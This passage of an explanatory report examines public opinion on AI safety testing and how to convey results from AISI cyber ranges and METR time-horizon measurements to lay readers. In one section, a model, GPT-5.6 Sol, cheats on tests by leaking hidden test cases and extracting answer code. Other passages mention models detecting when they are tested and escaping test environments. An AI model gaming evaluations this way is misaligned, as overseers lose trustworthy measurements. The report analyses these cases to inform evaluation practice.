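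The size of these majorities depends partly on how the questions were asked. Verasight's published answers on disclosure range from strong support to strong opposition and add up to 100%, with no undecided category. AIPI included a "not sure" option and gave arguments on both sides, including that government testing could slow American AI development.

| Survey | Question | For | Against | Not sure |
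|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Companies must disclose safety-test results | 89% | 11% | No figure |
| AIPI | Government safety testing of AI models | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| AIPI | Required government review, rather than voluntary | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Stone | Government power to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, rather than trust in companies | 78% | 10% | 11% |

Among AIPI respondents who gave an opinion, 72% supported government testing, still well below 89%. The different subjects and the arguments against testing may explain the rest of the gap. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports a margin of 20 to 1 for the White House's move towards safety procedures, while AIPI's margin for government testing was less than 3 to 1. A politician who quotes either ratio should also quote the question. Support for testing and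 disclosure is still well ahead of opposition in all of these polls, including the one that mentioned the drawbacks.

None of the survey questions about disclosure mentioned that test details can help attackers or that published test questions can leak into training data. People who support disclosure might therefore accept some secrecy once they had heard these reasons for it, and they have not endorsed publishing every test record.

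Many people want governments to act but doubt that they will do it well. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In the detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2026), 67% had not too much confidence or none in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. In both surveys, 59% had that little confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 US adults in May, and 67% thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. In Britain, 80% of Stone's respondents had little or no trust in the government's ability to control AI.

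People can want oversight of AI while doubting the current overseer, which may explain why independent experts did so much better than the government in Gallup's survey. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, found a similar order when it asked Americans who should determine how such AI develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three choices, and AI companies came fourth. These answers give some support to people who would leave testing to experts, although most respondents prefer experts who do not work for the developer.

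In the British survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 88% of respondents said it was important that governments or regulators, and not just companies, could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The share who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72% in two years. Half did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views and values, while 27% did.

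The evidence from poorer countries is thinner. A 2023 poll for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, included a direct question about testing but covered only nine rich countries. The share of people who agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. The Melbourne study also covered many poorer countries, but its published findings concern AI in general. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, in Rwanda's New Times, reports that 70% of the whole sample thought regulation necessary and 46% were willing to trust AI systems. According to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, 43% considered existing regulation adequate.

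Gillespie and colleagues also found that people in advanced economies reported less AI training and literacy than people in emerging ones, which counts against the assumption that poorer countries most need educating about AI. But the survey was online, and online surveys tend to miss rural and less educated people in countries where many lack internet access. Little is still known about whether these people, such as Kenyan farmers, think a foreign institute should test models on their behalf.

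### Does distrust come from ignorance?

The deficit model is the belief that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it, and that more information will win them over. Critics named it, and few people use the term for their own views, but similar reasoning is common in AI policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute quotes Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who said in 2025 that in the past "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation". According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, the Tony Blair Institute has called for a national programme of education and outreach to "clear the fog" around AI, and pointed out that regular users of AI tend to be more trusting and optimistic.

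Some evidence supports this belief. A 2008 analysis of surveys from 40 countries, by Nick Allum and colleagues, found that people who know more scientific facts are slightly more favourable to science. American polling on AI shows a clearer pattern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July. Among people who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 29% expected it to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 9% of those who had not used it at all.

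However, people who already like AI probably use it more, so the difference does not show that using AI makes people optimistic. Heavy users were also nearly as dissatisfied with regulation as everyone else. Some 63% of them said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users. Trends over time also count against the deficit model. In the Gallup study with SCSP, Americans' self-reported knowledge rose by eight percentage points in a year, while trust stayed low and largely unchanged. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative.

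The classic case against the deficit model comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Heavy rain had left radioactive caesium on the hills where their sheep grazed. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area and said the ban would last three weeks. It then extended the ban indefinitely, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

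Wynne explains in his 1992 article *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* that government scientists had assumed the soil would trap the caesium. This happens in clay, but in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, grass absorbed the caesium again. The scientists also gave advice that ignored how hill farming works. To test whether a mineral would reduce contamination, they fenced sheep into small plots. Farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would do badly in pens and spoil the experiment, which the scientists later abandoned.

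The farmers also had an older reason for doubt, because a reactor at the nearby Sellafield nuclear site (then called Windscale) had caught fire in 1957. Some farmers suspected that their land had been contaminated long before Chernobyl. Officials assured them that the caesium was from Chernobyl, but later acknowledged that about half came from other sources, including the 1957 fire and weapons tests. A lecture on radioactivity would not have removed the farmers' distrust, because they had watched experts express too much certainty and had lived beside an institution with a history of secrecy.

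The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have argued, however, that the farmers were experts without qualifications, since they knew more than the scientists about sheep and hills. If so, their case supports consulting a wider range of experts, but not necessarily people with no relevant experience. Most people know nothing comparable about frontier models, but a nurse, a bank's security officer or a Telugu speaker may know something about how a model will be used that its testers do not.

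People with no technical knowledge can also have reasons to distrust the testers. In the CBS News poll, 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, although 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. Stone cites a British poll from September 2025 in which 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public interest. The test scores in a system card would not address these judgements about motives. NatCen, a British research organisation, adds that people's political values shape their attitudes to AI. The judgements about motives could be mistaken, but to change them a developer would have to deal with its own incentives, for example by showing that someone independent could delay a release.

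### Experiments on openness and acceptance

Surveys cannot show whether openness makes people accept decisions, because people who trust an institution may read more of what it publishes. Experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly assigned groups different amounts of information about the same decision.

The best-known study is *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, which Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues published in 2014. Participants read invented accounts of representatives making a decision in a school. In some versions, the representatives decided in private and gave no explanation. In others, they decided in private but carefully explained their reasons afterwards, and in others they opened the discussion itself. The researchers measured how far participants accepted the procedure.

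Openness could raise acceptance, but a good explanation after a private meeting was generally enough. Opening the discussion raised acceptance further only when the representatives came close to the ideal of listening to each other and arguing on the merits, not when they engaged in ordinary bargaining. A developer might therefore gain much of the acceptance that openness can bring by explaining why it released a model, without publishing its internal arguments.

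In another experiment, de Fine Licht found that openness helped less when a decision involved trade-offs with people's lives and health than when it concerned something like culture or leisure. A developer that publishes its threshold for help with biological weapons has to admit that it tolerates some risk of deaths, as does any developer that releases a model. Seeing this trade-off may make some readers less willing to accept the decision. National culture may also affect how people respond to openness. A 2013 study by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues found that government transparency in the Netherlands and South Korea did little for trust and sometimes reduced it, especially in South Korea.

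More recent experiments have looked at decisions made by algorithms. One, published by Grimmelikhuijsen in 2023, used two invented cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. He varied whether the algorithm was open to inspection and whether the person affected received an explanation. Explanations raised trust more than access did, although the effects differed between the two cases. This fits the distinction between secrecy and lack of technical knowledge, since most people gain little from access to an algorithm they cannot read.

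More explanation does not always increase trust. René Kizilcec studied 103 students in an online course where classmates graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received a short explanation of the adjustment. The benefit disappeared when they also got the raw grades and fuller details. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally, regardless of how much explanation they received. Disclosure about AI testing may likewise matter most to people who dislike a decision to release a model, and they may also be the most likely to find fault with a 200-page system card.

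A British consultation on an AI tool for social care had a similar result but is much weaker evidence. According to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*, support grew as people came to understand how the system worked and how humans reviewed its output. The tool's supplier was among those promoting the result, and the report does not describe a comparison group.

None of these experiments involved a private company releasing a frontier model. School decisions and essay grades affect a known group of people, who can often appeal, whereas a release can affect people in other countries who have no way to appeal. Any effect of disclosure could therefore differ in size, and perhaps in direction.

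### When trust and good testing come apart

Disclosure can reduce acceptance for a good reason. An honest report might reveal that a model escaped its test environment, or that evaluators had three days instead of a month. If readers then trust the developer less, the disclosure has worked. Developers who expect this reaction have a reason to stay silent, and the loss of trust may be unfair if a competitor hides the same fault. In a 2025 paper, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people who admitted using AI in their work were trusted less than people who did not mention it. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, which gives people who expect to be found out some reason to disclose it.

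In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Clear information about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust. If AI testing is similar, a frank system card could lose a developer customers at first but make its later statements more credible.

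Other evidence suggests that empty reassurance can build trust, at least briefly. Malin Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use an app that recommended meals. Some received a real explanation of each recommendation, some received none, and some received a "placebic" explanation, which sounded like a reason but contained no information. The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The sample was very small and the stakes were low, but the finding is worrying for AI testing because few readers can distinguish a meaningful statement about "rigorous external evaluation" from an empty one.

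Average trust is therefore a poor measure of whether disclosure works, as a hypothetical experiment illustrates. Half the participants read about a developer with sound tests, and half about one with faulty tests. Within each half, some participants see nothing published by the developer, some see a reassuring statement, and some see a clear report of its tests.

| What people read (invented) | Accept release after sound tests | Accept release after faulty tests | Average |
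|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reassuring statement | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Clear report | 65% | 30% | 47.5% |

The reassuring statement produces the highest average acceptance, and the clear report produces less acceptance than no disclosure. But only the report helps people tell the two developers apart, with a 35-percentage-point gap in acceptance between them. Anyone who wants trust to follow trustworthiness should measure that gap, though a company that wants a smooth launch has more reason to measure the average.

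The effect of a report also depends on who publishes it. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of US adults trust information from government agencies. A favourable federal test result might persuade few of the people who most doubt the developer, even if the testing was good. An unfavourable one might be more convincing, because people could see that the administration had little to gain from publishing it.

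## Explaining a test result to non-specialists

Most people hear about a test from a news story or a short announcement, and few go on to read the system card. A lay explanation has to give them enough to judge how much the result matters, in a few sentences and without specialist terms. It should include:

- the question the test answers
- who ran it, and whether the developer could edit or block the report
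- which version of the model they tested, and which safeguards were on
- the result as a count, such as "6 of 10 attempts"
- how far chance could have moved that count
- what the testers left out
- what result would have changed the release decision

News coverage can mislead readers badly when it leaves some of these out. In December 2026, several outlets reported on Zero Energy, an invented company's simulated network that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in just over five hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers had disabled the model's cyber safeguards. The five-hour run was the quickest. The median was 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The Polish technology site Benchmark.pl ran the headline *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je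 miesiącami* (2026), which means "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it". A reader would picture a chatbot that anyone can use getting into real British systems.

The opening paragraph of Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains the result well. It reports that the model, with its safeguards off, succeeded in all 12 attempts in a simulation with no security team, and that a setup error gave it a head start. Mathur's otherwise careful *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the right counts and mentions the setup error, but it wrongly describes Zero Energy as a "weakly defended" network with "stronger security controls". AISI used "weakly defended" to describe an older, easier exercise.

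A test's limits can make its result look better or worse than it should. Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no one was watching the network and AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections. But AISI thought that a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A journalist who quoted only the first point would make the result sound less worrying than Haigh thinks it is.

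Explanations often leave out what result would have changed the decision. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber abilities by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this, since AISI gave the models an objective and no instructions for reaching it. If a company would release a model whether it solved none of the 12 runs or all of them, the company cannot cite the test as a reason for the release, though the test may still be useful to people who defend networks.

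### A simulated attack called "The Last Ones"

AISI's older exercise, "The Last Ones", is a good example because its results are simple but easy to read too much into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a 32-step attack on a company network, from looking around to taking over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished it in 6 of 10.

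| What a lay reader needs | AISI's April test |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model take over a small company network without help, once it has got in? |
| Tester | AISI, a government institute |
| Version and safeguards | An early version of Claude Mythos Preview; AISI's post does not mention safeguards |
| Count | 3 of 10 attempts finished |
| Uncertainty | The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60% |
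| Left out | Networks with active defenders; attempts with more computing than AISI allowed |
| Effect on a decision | AISI's post names no result that would have changed one |

Ten attempts are too few to show that the model's success rate doubled in a month. A model with a true success rate of 45% could easily complete three of ten attempts one month and six the next. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) gave the May counts correctly and presented them as a rapid advance.

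The 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to show this uncertainty. It contains every true success rate that would put the observed count within about two standard errors of what one would expect. For a model that succeeds in a proportion p of n attempts, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 3 of 10, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31% to 83%.

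| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 ("The Last Ones", April) | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 ("The Last Ones", May) | 31% to 83% |
| 30 of 100 (invented) | 22% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 (invented) | 50% to 69% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | 76% to 100% |

Both results for "The Last Ones" are compatible with any true success rate between 31% and 60%. With 100 attempts each, the same percentages would give ranges that don't overlap. The table also shows that a model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs could still have a true success rate of about 76%.

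Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the results is too large to be luck, so overlap alone is not enough to decide. A more direct check uses 20 playing cards, one for each attempt, with nine marked "finished" for the attempts that succeeded across both months. If you shuffle the cards and deal two piles of ten, one pile will have at least three more marked cards than the other about 37% of the time. A gap as large as the one between April and May would therefore be common even if the two versions were equally good.

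The newer version may still be better. In AISI's second exercise, "Cooling Tower", it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version never did. If the April version also had ten attempts and the two were equally capable, all three successes would go to the newer version about one time in ten. The two exercises together are better evidence of improvement than "The Last Ones" alone. The number of steps completed would also help, since an attempt that stops at step 31 counts as a failure just as one that stops at step 2 does. The April version averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

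The interval accounts only for chance variation from the small number of attempts. It assumes that every attempt had the same chance of success and that no attempt affected another. More attempts would not show whether the model could evade a security team, because the exercise does not include one and does not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

The model's name also causes confusion. AISI used "Claude Mythos Preview" for both versions. Anthropic then released Claude Mythos 5, which the research organisation Epoch AI described as modestly better on cyber benchmarks. People who disagree about how dangerous "Mythos" is may be discussing different models.

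A newspaper could have printed this paragraph in May:

> The UK's AI Security Institute has reported that an AI model took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. In April, an earlier version of the model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10. These figures alone do not show that the new version is better, because ten attempts are too few. Its true success rate could be from about 31% to 83%, and the earlier version's from 11% to 60%. The institute told the model to attack and gave it access to the network at the start. Nobody was defending the network, so the test does not show whether the model could defeat a well-protected company. The model might have done better with more computing power. The institute does not decide whether models are released, and it did not name a score that would have changed such a decision.

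The paragraph mentions that AISI told the model to attack because some readers would otherwise think it attacked unprompted. It leaves out the exercise's name, the 32 steps and the statistical method because few readers would miss them. An editor who needs to cut more could drop the percentages and keep the sentence saying that ten attempts are too few.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is harder to explain than a count because it turns hundreds of successes and failures into a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

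METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For other tasks, it relies on estimates. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. One way to write such a curve is

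chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If an invented model had a horizon of 2 hours and b were 1, it would have an 80% chance on 30-minute tasks, 50% on 2-hour tasks and 20% on 8-hour tasks.

A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, but many people read it as how long a model can work alone. A model that succeeds at such a task is usually several times faster than a person. Others overstate what doubling the horizon means. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. But in a January post for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors explains that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that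 AI can do. Even if a model needs help half as often, its mistakes will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix.

The 50% is also easy to misunderstand. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer therefore could not assume that it had an even chance of success on a particular two-hour task.

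A horizon for software is also a poor guide to other work. The METR author reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, METR's tasks need no background knowledge, so they suit someone new to a project, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee might do the same work much faster.

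The estimates are imprecise too. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The author admits having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. The long-term trend is more reliable, since errors of this size matter less when horizons have grown from seconds to hours. Some of METR's own staff think the chart gets too much weight. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, as saying people are "reading too much into the graph".

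Critics doubt that the chart describes real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in the original study no model succeeded at more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which METR considered closer to real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks inside those companies than forecasts based on the chart suggest, and that the gap is growing. This is a strong objection to using the chart to predict when AI will replace researchers, but a weaker one to the measurement itself, because METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs.

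METR has since changed its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* in November. The update adds longer tasks and tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a story in *MIT Technology Review*. One task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

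#### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported time horizons of about 11, 71 and over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same runs. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software, and the figure depended on how METR scored the cheating.

METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

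An invented example shows why the scoring matters so much. A model attempts an 8-hour task six times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly once and cheating three times. If this task were the only evidence and b were 1, the formula would give the horizons in the third column.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate (invented) | Horizon (invented) | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
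| Count it as failure | 2 of 6 | 4 hours | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard those runs | 2 of 3 | 16 hours | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | 5 of 6 | 40 hours | Over 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for measuring whether the model can do the work as instructed, but it may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

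METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR said their review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

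The headline of Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* is a good lay summary because it reports the failed measurement instead of choosing a number. A newspaper could add: "Depending on how the testers scored its cheating, the model could do half of the software tasks that take a person 11 hours, or half of those that take several weeks, and the testers do not trust either figure." Someone who wanted to advertise the model, or to frighten people about it, could quote only the higher figure, 270 hours.

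### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Developers and officials may leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, using facts on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some participants saw a single number, some saw it with a range, and others were told only in words that the number was uncertain.

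People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers described the uncertainty in words. This supports printing "31% to 83%" rather than "the results are subject to some uncertainty". But the ranges in the experiments were mostly narrower than those for "The Last Ones", and participants had less reason to suspect the source of a commercial motive. People might lose more trust in a developer that reports a very wide range, and they should if the developer has based a confident claim on ten attempts.

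*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland et al., 2020), a *Nature* comment article written partly by the same researchers, gives broader advice. It advises communicators to inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainty, state how good the evidence is, and warn against likely misunderstandings. METR's FAQ about the time horizon is a good example of the last rule.

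Avoiding persuasion is hard because a writer can choose which true statements to report. "AI hacker doubles its success rate in a month" and "AI fails four times in ten against an undefended network" both describe the May result. The first would suit someone campaigning for tighter rules, and the second a company about to release the model. Reporting both counts with the number of attempts is less useful to either side. Balance requires a newspaper to mention serious disagreement about what the exercise proves, but not to find somebody who disputes that the model finished six attempts.

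AISI's post on Mythos Preview also advises organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems. This is useful advice for a public body to give, but readers should be able to separate it from the result. Somebody could accept that the model finished three attempts and still think their small charity has more urgent problems.

A label is much quicker to read than a paragraph. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels that certify AI products. Labels increased people's trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about data and privacy, but were less suited to worries about how well a system performs.

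These results suggest that labels could help companies sell AI, but they do not show that labels help people tell good products from bad ones. A label with lax requirements might raise trust just as much, like the reassuring statement in the invented experiment on disclosure. It is also unclear what a label on a frontier model would certify, since AISI refuses to call any model safe. It could certify facts about the testing instead, for example that an independent organisation had at least 20 business days with the model and could publish its findings without the developer's approval. Readers could still mistake that for a claim that the model is safe, so the label would have to state its limits in large type.

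### Reporting standards, grades and trends

A lay explanation can only be as good as the report behind it. For example, a journalist cannot calculate a confidence interval if the developer does not publish how many attempts the model had. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues (2025) tried to improve these reports with *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for describing tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and produced a three-page template. It covers what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results informed the developer's decisions.

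STREAM covers most of what a newspaper needs, and its questions would suit cyber tests with little change. But it is voluntary and meant for developers and the specialists who review their reports. A system card could follow it fully and still be unreadable to everyone else. Developers could fix this with little effort by putting a short lay summary above each completed template.

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose a different kind of standard, "Verification Coverage", to appear beside ability scores in system cards. It concerns a particular use of a model and has six parts, each of which scores 1 if it is present and properly documented, and 0 if not:

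- the share of real use that falls within the approved purpose
- a way to check the model's outputs
- monitoring for failures after release
- a named person or organisation that is responsible
- a way for people affected to get reasons and appeal
- conditions, set in advance, for withdrawing the model

The overall score is the lowest of the six scores, so one missing part is enough to block approval. The health ministry in the earlier invented example might have everything except a way for patients to complain. An average would give its assistant 5 out of 6, or 83%, which sounds good. Under Konrad and colleagues' rule it gets 0, and the ministry must fix the problem before its clinics use the assistant.

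This is easy to explain and prevents a company from hiding a serious gap behind good scores elsewhere. But somebody has to decide what counts as "properly documented", and a barely adequate appeal process scores the same as an excellent one. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a validated score. It also suits a hospital or bank better than the release of a frontier model, which has no single approved purpose, and it would not stop a criminal who uses the model without approval.

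Company grades are even simpler. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute has a panel of outside experts grade developers from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI. A newspaper can print these grades without explaining any test, and no company wants the lowest grade.

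The index grades companies, so a C+ is almost no evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous. The grades also depend on which areas the institute includes and how the experts judge them. The institute is a campaign group, although it publishes the evidence behind the grades. Anthropic was only in the middle group in the 2025 transparency index, because that index measures disclosure about many other subjects. Someone choosing between two companies should find out what a grade measures before comparing it with another.

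AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not grade companies or models, so readers are less likely to make too much of one lucky run. But trends can go out of date quickly. In November 2025, a month before the report appeared, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. A public trends report should date every figure and be updated regularly between editions.

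AISI's later post on the same trend describes a single result with unusual care. AISI estimates that, with a fixed limit on computing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks are similar to AISI's own. This description gives a reporter almost everything needed to write an accurate headline.

### Crash tests and drug trials

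Writers often compare AI testing to crash tests, and the comparison has some merit. In its main frontal test, the US road safety agency drives a car into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour, measures the forces on dummies and publishes a rating of up to five stars. Buyers can understand the stars without knowing any engineering. The agency runs the same test on competing cars, and carmakers do not score their own results.

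The stars, like AI scores, apply only to situations similar to the test. The agency warns that buyers can compare frontal ratings only between cars of similar weight, because the test imitates a collision between two similar cars. A small car with five stars may protect its driver less than a large one with four if the two collide. A time horizon likewise applies only to tasks like those METR tested.

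A crash-test rating and an AI test score mean different things. More stars mean a safer car, but a higher score on a test like "The Last Ones" means a more dangerous ability. A developer could also lower the risk without changing the score, by adding safeguards that testers switch off. Crash tests mainly measure how well a car protects the people inside it, whereas the worst harms from a frontier model may fall on people who never used it.

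Model testing also differs from car crash testing because attackers search for weak points in a model's safeguards, which a crash barrier cannot do to a car. A model's score can rise considerably after a week of work to elicit its capabilities, while a car's result does not depend on how hard the engineers try to make it crash. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, but most cars cannot distinguish a crash test from an accident. Volkswagen's emissions scandal is a better comparison here, because the company's software detected official tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted.

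People may also think that crash tests give the US government more control than they do. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and the government does not approve each model before sale. It can order a recall afterwards, but nobody can recall an AI model that people have already downloaded.

Drug trials are a better comparison for uplift studies, because in both, researchers can randomly assign people to a group that gets the product or one that does not, and compare the results. Trials also show why sample size matters. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, because even at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Ten attempts at a simulated attack, or a few hundred tests without misbehaviour, provide even less evidence about rare failures in a model that answers millions of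 requests a day.

Drug trials are an imperfect comparison for AI model tests because regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, while people can use a model for almost anything. In a drug trial, researchers also weigh benefits against harms in patients who have agreed to take part, whereas most tests of a model's dangerous abilities cover only harm. Researchers can give a new drug to volunteers, but they cannot let a model attack a real hospital, so they have to use a simulation and then argue about how closely it resembles the real thing.

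A comparison with drug trials may also give readers too much confidence in what happens after release. In *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a podcast series on lessons from other industries, Microsoft's policy director Amanda Craig Deckard says that drug regulators concentrate on tests before sale. Companies do not always carry out the later studies regulators require, partly because regulators have limited resources to enforce them. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that only 9% included a study designed to follow the device after it went on sale. Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in how governments regulate it, but it does not describe drug regulation favorably, whether it might want to copy that system or avoid it.

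A newspaper reporting on "The Last Ones" would do better to compare the model to a burglar whom a company hires to test its office building. The company lets the burglar in through the front door, sends the guards home, and counts how often the burglar reaches the safe. Readers can see that the exercise reveals something about the burglar's skill but little about a guarded building. The comparison still understates one risk, because anyone with access to a model and enough money can run a thousand copies of it at once, which is impossible with a burglar.

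## Auditors, public hearings and citizens' panels

Someone who reads a good newspaper report about a test is better informed but still cannot check the result or influence the release. Checking takes access and expertise, so most people have to rely on someone else to do it. Having a say means people's own views can change the decision. Residents near a chemical plant, for example, might read its safety report, rely on an inspector to visit it, or help decide how much pollution the town will accept. Even if the inspector finds that the plant obeys every rule, residents may still think the rules are too lax.

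Disclosure laws mostly inform the public. Auditors and other outside evaluators can carry out checks on the public's behalf, which improves the process behind a decision, and hearings and citizens' panels can let people take part. METR has argued that when developers impose risks on the public, people deserve to know what the developers are doing about those risks, and independent experts should scrutinise those efforts.

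### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

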